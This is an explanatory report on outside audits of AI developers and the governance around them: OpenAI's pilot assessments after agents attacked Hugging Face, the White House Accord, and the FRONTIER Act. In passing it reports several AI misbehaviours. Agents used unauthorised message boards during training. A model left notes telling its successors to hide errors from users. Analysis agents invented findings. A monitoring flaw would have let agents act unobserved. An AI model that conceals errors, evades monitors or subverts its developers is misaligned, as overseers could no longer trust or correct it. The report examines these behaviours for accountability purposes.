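Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often managed other agents. Wijk and colleagues do not say what percentage of the analysis they delegated, but the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the humans inspected selected excerpts. METR took no payment for the inquiry, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run the agents.

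The analysis agents were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while making a figure, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two datasets. When reading transcripts, they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, and one did not say outright that an act was plainly deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up roughly 5% of the agents involved. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them but doubted that they would have caught one. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later complained on X that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

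Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in six days. The weakness matters more for their descriptions of what the agents were thinking than for simpler findings, such as which models took part, since some of those descriptions rest on summaries that no human fully checked against the transcripts.

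OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. The private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their substantive claims.

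In a second exercise that summer, with a narrower scope and stricter terms, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. The researchers could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

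### The terms of the four agreements

On September 12, after details of the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, Apollo Research argued for such access on the grounds that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which originated much earlier in development.

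The agreements of November 16 are more limited. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes OpenAI's post and Apollo's announcement at length, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports who is being paid.

| Assessor | Question | Length and team | Access | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Four months, six people | Relevant code, training data and records; some unreleased models and intermediate versions; approved staff | Two reports, less confidential material | Paid |
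| METR | How do models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? A second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope | Not reported | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, less confidential material | Unpaid, may take computing credits |
| Transluce | How good and how broad are the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in development? | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI | Unpaid, may take computing credits |
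| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems during training? | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | Paid |

METR has the most freedom within its assigned area. It may decide what to look for in the chosen run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success) and how to test the model. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including a study of internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller. Mother Jones notes that METR had also said outsiders running experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

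Transluce will mostly judge OpenAI's tests. If it finds them poor, that will weaken every assurance OpenAI has based on them, but it will not show that any model is dangerous.

Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, which is closer to lending expertise than to checking the company under the Frontier Model Forum's distinction. In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though it is still a paid supplier.

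None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Mowshowitz considers an outside evaluator's main job. Transluce's follow-up in 2027 would come closest, since it should cover how test results affect the decision to release a model.

### How scope shapes Apollo's verdict

In the pilot, Apollo Research will assess four claims about subversion, which covers a model's attempts to undermine the rules and safeguards that keep it or its successors under human control. The claims appear to be Apollo's own, because in October it published an argument that every safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) must make four claims about scheming.

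1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

One report covers the first claim, and a second covers the other three. Apollo may examine only agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, if it poses a security risk or if it is valuable intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data make the company look bad.

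The choice of period has a large effect on the third claim. Suppose models had attempted subversion in three of the past twelve months, and Apollo could examine the records of two. If Apollo drew the two months at random, it would miss every attempt about 55% of the time. If OpenAI picked them and knew which months had no attempts, Apollo could always miss them. Apollo could also miss the attempts if OpenAI acted in good faith, because the most recent records may be the easiest to hand over and may date from after a fix.

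For the first claim, the important choice is which training runs Apollo sees. OpenAI has said that its agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If the earliest run Apollo sees is from July, it could find that the model was already using such boards but not learn what had rewarded that behaviour.

The second claim depends partly on the evidence for the first. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A developer may also have trained a model to do well on the test. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies whether AI models resist shutdown, says that only access to training data and logs can show whether this happened with a shutdown test. Without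 those records, Apollo could report a good score accurately but misinterpret it.

The value of the third claim depends in turn on the fourth. A clean monitoring record is reassuring if the monitors would have noticed an attempt, and the flaw that METR and Redwood found in the summer would have let agents act unnoticed. If Apollo concludes that subversive reasoning can go undetected, it should also be less confident that none took place.

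Apollo could therefore defend the statement "We found no attempts at subversion by one model in September's records", but a hurried reader or a press office might turn it into "OpenAI's models do not attempt subversion". Apollo's main protection against this is its right to publish its methods, its limits and the questions it could not assess.

A narrow scope also has advantages. Six people with four months are more likely to answer four defined questions than to complete a general inspection, and others can later disprove a claim about a named model and period.

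### How one finding would reach the public

OpenAI has published evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Suppose Apollo is examining an unreleased successor, and an engineer knows that transcripts with such instructions earned higher rewards than those without. That fact would count heavily against the first claim.

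The engineer must first be able to raise the matter with Apollo. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only an engineer on the list can therefore raise the matter in confidence, and any follow-up about confidential information still goes through OpenAI.

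Apollo now knows about the rewards but still cannot publish. It may use information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If the training run is in scope, Apollo can compare the rewards itself. It might find, for example, that the average is 0.71 with the notes and 0.58 without, and it would then no longer need the engineer's account or OpenAI's confirmation.

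OpenAI may next ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. For example, OpenAI might argue that the two averages reveal how it designs rewards. Apollo could then report that training had rewarded concealment in one run and explain that readers cannot judge how strong the incentive was without the figures. The same information can be both confidential and embarrassing, and no account of the terms mentions anyone outside the two organisations who would decide which of these was the reason for a request.

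If the run is out of scope, Apollo has only the conversation. OpenAI may attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusion on the first claim. As with METR's objections at Anthropic, the public would learn that something was missing but not how much it mattered. A committee of the OpenAI foundation's board would still receive the full report and may also question the assessors.

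The attestation rule has a sensible purpose, since engineers can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a formal statement commits the company to an account that others can later hold against it. But OpenAI can both decline to attest to a fact and exclude from scope the records that would let Apollo prove it.

Apollo Research has in effect defended what Shlegeris calls evidence-laundering, arguing that it makes a developer's claims more credible without revealing the developer's secrets. This works when the assessor has seen everything relevant, but less well when the developer has chosen part of what the assessor sees, because readers may take the assessor's reputation as a guarantee of evidence the assessor never saw.

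### Employee-like access and the three dismissals

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx said interviews "help you find your blind spots." Evaluators who read ordinary staff messages can find problems that nobody thought to include in the audit's scope, which is much of the value of having an employee's access. Anthropic, by comparison, encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues.

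Mother Jones adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams, and argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the magazine describes largely match those in other accounts. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls METR's scope extremely narrow but thinks the collaborations are a reasonable first step. Mowshowitz similarly says that the partners are credible and that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but that the terms do not meet Altman's promise.

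OpenAI's post does not mention that promise. The company told Boise State Public Radio that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads outside assurance at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This addresses the complaint that the access is trivial, but not the complaint that OpenAI decides what the access is for.

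The harshest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. All three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face inquiry and see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors really get an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more, and said that colleagues had no good answer when asked why the negotiations were happening at all.

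The reason OpenAI dismissed them is disputed. Mowshowitz paraphrases the stated reason as some form of inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety, and leaves open whether that was justified. OpenAI could have had an ordinary reason to act if the three disclosed material they had no right to share. But if they shared only what the investigators needed, OpenAI punished the cooperation that an embedded assessment requires. Their criticism of the November terms does not settle the question, since people who have lost their jobs may be both aggrieved and well informed.

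The dismissals could affect Apollo's work whichever account is right. An engineer on the approved list who is deciding how much to say about a training run will know that three colleagues who worked with outside investigators no longer work at OpenAI. Apollo won't know about conversations that employees decide not to start, so it can't report them as it can a refused attestation.

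## Company boards as the final judges under the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI announced its four assessors, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump told federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Under the Accord, outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The committee's members are directors and don't need any skill in testing AI.

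*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists who signed for each company: Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Sundar Pichai of Google; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; Elon Musk of xAI; and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

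### Four layers on one page

The Accord takes up a single page, plus signatures. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
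2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

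The companies must resolve problems promptly, but have no deadline for doing so or for hiring an auditor. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists other omissions: auditors' qualifications, standards of independence, testing methods, publication of results, penalties and a supervising agency. The companies can choose their own auditors, and have agreed only to meet regularly to work out common standards. Neither the auditor nor anyone a model might harm has a right of appeal.

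The phrase "operating as intended" also narrows the auditor's job. Suppose the maker of Larch designed its filters to let through no more than 5% of serious attempts to get help with an intrusion. An auditor who measures a rate of 4% can truthfully report that the filters operate as intended. Whether 5% is tolerable is a question about the risk threshold, which the Accord leaves to the company. The committee must see that problems are fixed, but the Accord does not require it to hold back a release until they are.

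### A bad finding at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI is about to release Larch with a failure-rate limit of 2%, and its outside auditor finds a rate of 4%. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, is the first to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. It reads a report on them and can then ask for more tests or recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards.

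The chief executive, or a designee, then makes the decision and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The group is therefore an adviser, and it may never hear from the auditor, because under the framework it can choose whether to seek outside opinions.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, describes the conditions on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring. Under these conditions, the committee can, at least on paper, require safety measures, up to halting a model's release.

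Some evidence suggests that the committee has used this power. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, testified during the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice formally requested a model's delay, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, and the board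 committee may oversee them. If the committee sees only some of these decisions, its oversight depends on whoever selects them.

A separate policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. It rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who governs deployment.

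A recent release shows how hard it is for outsiders to find out who advised what. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. On November 5, 2026, it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it had rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. This may have been a good decision, since vetting is itself a safeguard and OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. For major deployments, the framework commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations, its reasoning and, for models beyond the "High" threshold, information about safeguards, though OpenAI may redact or summarise this material where necessary.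 The framework does not specifically require OpenAI to publish what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the chief executive followed the advice.

### A bad finding at Anthropic

Anthropic gives its board a smaller role in individual cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the procedure under the version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy that preceded version 3. Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. The two executives made the final decision, then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release.

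The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their main power is to choose directors, eventually a majority of them. The Trust also received the report on safeguards and any outside feedback. If an auditor had failed Larch under this procedure, the trustees would have known before the release, but they had no veto. They could have objected and, in time, chosen different directors. The board could have overruled the chief executive through its ordinary authority over management.

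| | OpenAI | Anthropic, before version 3 of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff and, at times, outside experts |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who oversees | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Who can overrule | That committee, or the board | The board, through its general authority |

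Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released in 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. The people who decide now matter more, because they have more discretion over findings that would once have required the company to stop. As a signatory of the Accord, Anthropic has also committed to an independent board committee, which Stelling and colleagues did not find in its earlier policy.

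### Unclear vetoes across the industry

Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Nine scored at least 50% for having a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, but the frameworks were generally unclear about who made the final decision or could veto it. A company can describe in detail the reports and thresholds that lead up to a decision without saying whether anyone can stop the chief executive.

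OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% on oversight by a board risk committee. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, scored 10% or less. Those four are among the six companies that signed the Accord, so they had promised a kind of committee that their frameworks barely mentioned. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils, but a later version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

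All twelve companies scored zero on whether they had committed not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic's later agreement with METR goes some way towards such a commitment. The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company with a vague framework may have a strong committee that it has never described.

### The directors' power and duties

A board has a great advantage over an outside auditor because it can delay a product, move money to safety work or dismiss the chief executive. It can also weigh matters that no technical team controls. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin. Engineers can measure this cost and report what the monitoring catches, but someone with authority over the whole budget has to decide whether to pay for it.

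Legal power may not be enough, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. After it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The dispute was not about an audit, but it suggests that a board would struggle to enforce an unpopular safety decision if staff and investors sided with management.

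Directors also have legal duties that an outside evaluator lacks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, for allegedly having no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. Courts in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, are much less willing to fault a board that considered the evidence and made a bad decision. The law therefore gives directors a strong reason to set up a committee and read the auditor's report, but a weaker reason to accept its conclusions.

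Board members owe these duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, so a board could fulfill them and still make a decision that is bad for the public. Suppose releasing Larch would earn its maker $2 billion but carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. If the company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders can lose no more than that. Their expected loss is $1 billion, so the release looks profitable to them. The expected loss to society as a whole is $5 billion, which is more than the release would earn.

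OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. On safety and security, however, OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On Larch, this rule would point to the $5 billion. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly defined which decisions count as safety and security. A board could therefore treat the timing of a release as ordinary business.

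### What audit committees suggest about expertise

Research on company accounts offers some evidence about what makes a board committee effective. Most large companies have an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts and the outside auditor. A correction to published accounts is a visible sign that this oversight failed.

In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004) studied 88 American companies that corrected their annual results between 1991 and 1999 without any allegation of fraud. They matched each with a similar company that had made no correction. Corrections were less common where the audit committee was independent and active, and where it included at least one financial expert.

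In *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, Agrawal and Chadha (2005) used a similar design to compare 159 companies that corrected their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with 159 that did not. They found no relation between corrections and the independence of the board or audit committee, but corrections were less likely when an independent director on either body had financial expertise.

The type of expertise may matter too. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, examined share prices over the three days around 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees. Investors reacted favourably to accounting experts but showed no reaction to directors whose financial expertise came from elsewhere, such as running a company.

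None of these studies proves that experts prevent errors, since careful companies may be more likely to recruit them. Expertise also failed at Enron, where a former accounting professor chaired the audit committee before the company collapsed in 2001 in one of the largest accounting frauds in American history. Still, the evidence for expertise is more consistent than the evidence for independence alone, and the Accord requires only independence, so a committee of retired executives would satisfy it.

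For Larch, one director who understands testing could ask whether 200 attempts were enough, or whether the testers had used real attackers' methods. A committee without such a director would have to take the word of either the auditor or management. Kolter is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, so OpenAI's committee has at least one member who can ask these questions. But an expert on an AI committee will have less to rely on than an accountant would, because AI safety lacks accounting's settled rules and long record of past mistakes.

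### What management tells the directors

Even an expert committee can act only on what it knows, and Not For Private Gain's account of the weeks before the Hugging Face attack shows how many decisions can be made below board level. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The public does not know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about any of this before the attack.

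A committee that received reports from every team might have connected these events. But OpenAI's committee has only part-time members and no publicly known staff of its own for overseeing the company. Altman sat on the committee until September 2024. As of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter was also on the company's board, and two recently appointed directors ran businesses that were significant OpenAI customers.

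The Accord could make it harder for managers to soften or delay bad news, because the outside auditor reports to the committee as well as to management. Much depends on who hires the auditor. At American listed companies, the law makes the audit committee responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside accountants, so managers cannot easily dismiss a firm for being difficult. The Accord requires only that "the company" partner with an auditor, which leaves management free to choose the auditor, agree on the audit's scope and decide whether to renew the contract.

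### When a committee ignores the auditor

The Accord would provide no penalty if OpenAI's committee read the report on Larch and allowed the release anyway. When asked whether the Accord was binding, Trump said "I think it's morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain what it would do.

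The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might still punish a company that breaks a public promise. The FTC would have its strongest case against a company that never hired an auditor or formed a committee. It would have a much weaker case if the committee met, read the report and judged the risk acceptable, because the company would have kept its promise.

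State attorneys general may have more influence over OpenAI, since California and Delaware made its commitments on safety decisions conditions of the restructuring. In November 2026, California sued the company, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as ITPro reported. But such a lawsuit can take years, and the hospitals at risk from Larch cannot bring one on the state's behalf. Before the release, they could only write to the directors, who would not have to reply or show them the auditor's report.

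## The FRONTIER Act and rival federal proposals

Under the White House Accord, a board committee can read a bad audit report and still allow the model's release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would legally require the largest AI developers to undergo outside assessment and let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model in an emergency. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. It depends on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to judge developers' safety measures.

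The bill is far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two House committees, chiefly Energy and Commerce. Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Then Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, and on November 19 Trahan released an outline of a new version. The full text was not yet public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

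The new version would let stricter state laws survive. The July text, still the only complete version, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan names laws in California, New York and Illinois as its targets. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the main committee.

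### Three tiers of developer

Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
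| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, estimates that the top tier holds roughly five companies. It also welcomes that the bottom tier has no revenue requirement, since an earlier draft would have let a rich laboratory with no sales train frontier models with no duties. Such a laboratory would still escape both kinds of audit, however much it spent, because the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending. Commerce may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

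The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon (including a cyber weapon) that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control. Larch would pose such a risk if criminals could use it to disable a whole region's hospitals at once. A hundred separate intrusions that each harmed a few patients would not count, even if the total harm were greater.

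### Following a framework and having a good one

Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor needs experience and technical staff but no licence. It examines records, systems and internal controls, describes any important departures from the framework and recommends improvements.

An IVO has the harder task of judging whether the framework, the company's governance, its monitoring and its response to known risks are adequate. If the framework lets Larch's filters miss up to 5% of serious attempts and the compliance auditor measures 4%, the company passes that audit. The IVO could accept the measurement and still conclude that a 5% limit is far too high.

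The standard for that conclusion comes from Congress. A company's measures are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. One natural way to apply this is to compare expected values. Suppose Larch would bring benefits worth $4 billion. If the filters leave a 1% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion and Larch fails, but at a 0.5% chance the expected loss is $2.5 billion and Larch passes. Testers can measure how often the filters fail, but they have no comparable way to measure whether the resulting chance of disaster is 1% or 0.5%.

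Someone must also put a value on patients' lives. Congress has set the threshold in words, but a private body of specialists would have to judge whether it has been met. Technical skill helps less with this decision than with any other in the bill.

The June draft had given IVOs both tasks for all large developers, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Separating the two tasks saves middle-tier companies some money, but it also means they never have to convince an outsider that their frameworks are adequate.

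The penalties also give developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks. A large developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million a day. A very large developer that follows a framework its IVO considers inadequate owes nothing, as long as it gives the IVO access and files its reports on time. Commerce could counter this through the minimum framework requirements that the bill tells it to issue within 180 days of enactment. The bill also calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but lists them among the rules for IVOs, and it is unclear whether Commerce could use them to make a developer fix anything.

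### What the IVO decides and what Commerce decides

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, would write the rules and license the IVOs.

| Decision | Who makes it for a very large developer |
|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Congress in general terms; the developer in its framework, within Commerce's minimum requirements |
| Scope and access | The IVO, which may request anything reasonably necessary; Commerce can order extra assessments |
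| Findings of fact | The IVO |
| Adequacy judgment | The IVO, using methods that Commerce approved in advance |
| Consequence | The developer, unless the Secretary issues an emergency order |
| Publication | The developer, which may redact; the Under Secretary reviews disputed redactions |
| Appeal | The Secretary, then the federal courts, for emergency orders |

An IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold unfavorable findings from the government. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommended fixes, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether it considers the response adequate. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

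If the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must rule on it within 30 days and may read the original in private. METR has no comparable official to settle its disputes with Anthropic. Neither the IVO nor a member of the public can request a ruling from the Under Secretary, and people cannot use freedom-of-information requests to obtain the reports that Commerce holds.

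To obtain a licence, an IVO submits a plan covering its tests and measures, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors, how it will prescribe and check fixes, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on granting and revoking licences. Commerce therefore influences an IVO's verdicts mainly by approving its methods beforehand, and has no power to rewrite the verdicts themselves.

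The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that submitted a misleading plan, departed seriously from it, lost its independence, failed to keep up with the technology or neglected its legal duties. An IVO also loses its licence if the models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards. It has a defence if it had reported the flaw and recommended a sufficient fix, and the safeguards were inadequate because the developer failed to make that fix. The bill provides no special appeal against revocation, which leaves ordinary court review of agency decisions.

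This last ground for revocation gives IVOs a reason to be strict, since a false pass, unlike a false fail, can put them out of business. But disasters are rare. If a lenient IVO's approvals leave a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance that one will expose the IVO within ten years is only about 10%. Until then, Commerce has to order repeat assessments to find bad verdicts. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because licensed IVOs are immune from claims over a catastrophe unless a victim proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

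### Emergency orders and the developer's appeal

The Secretary of Commerce is the only gatekeeper whose job is to judge a model's danger. The Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model from any tier after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary, a political appointee, makes the final decision and may act without a referral or ignore one. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment must apply them before the formal finding, though a provisional order can come first.

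The bill's odd definition of an imminent catastrophic risk affects how often the Secretary could use this power. It covers "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a material chance that exists today, even if any disaster would be years away. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and require that the disaster be close. The literal reading would let the Secretary stop Larch over weak filters, while the ordinary meaning would probably require evidence that someone was preparing an attack.

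Suppose the Secretary orders a halt to Larch.

1. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets a warning first, with a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step if the risk is too urgent and must then give written reasons.
2. The company has 10 days to request an expedited hearing. The Secretary must show it all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
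3. The Secretary rules within 30 days of the request. An officer chosen by the Secretary may run the hearing.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the ruling if that is sooner. To keep Larch off the market, the Secretary must replace it in time with a final order based on a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
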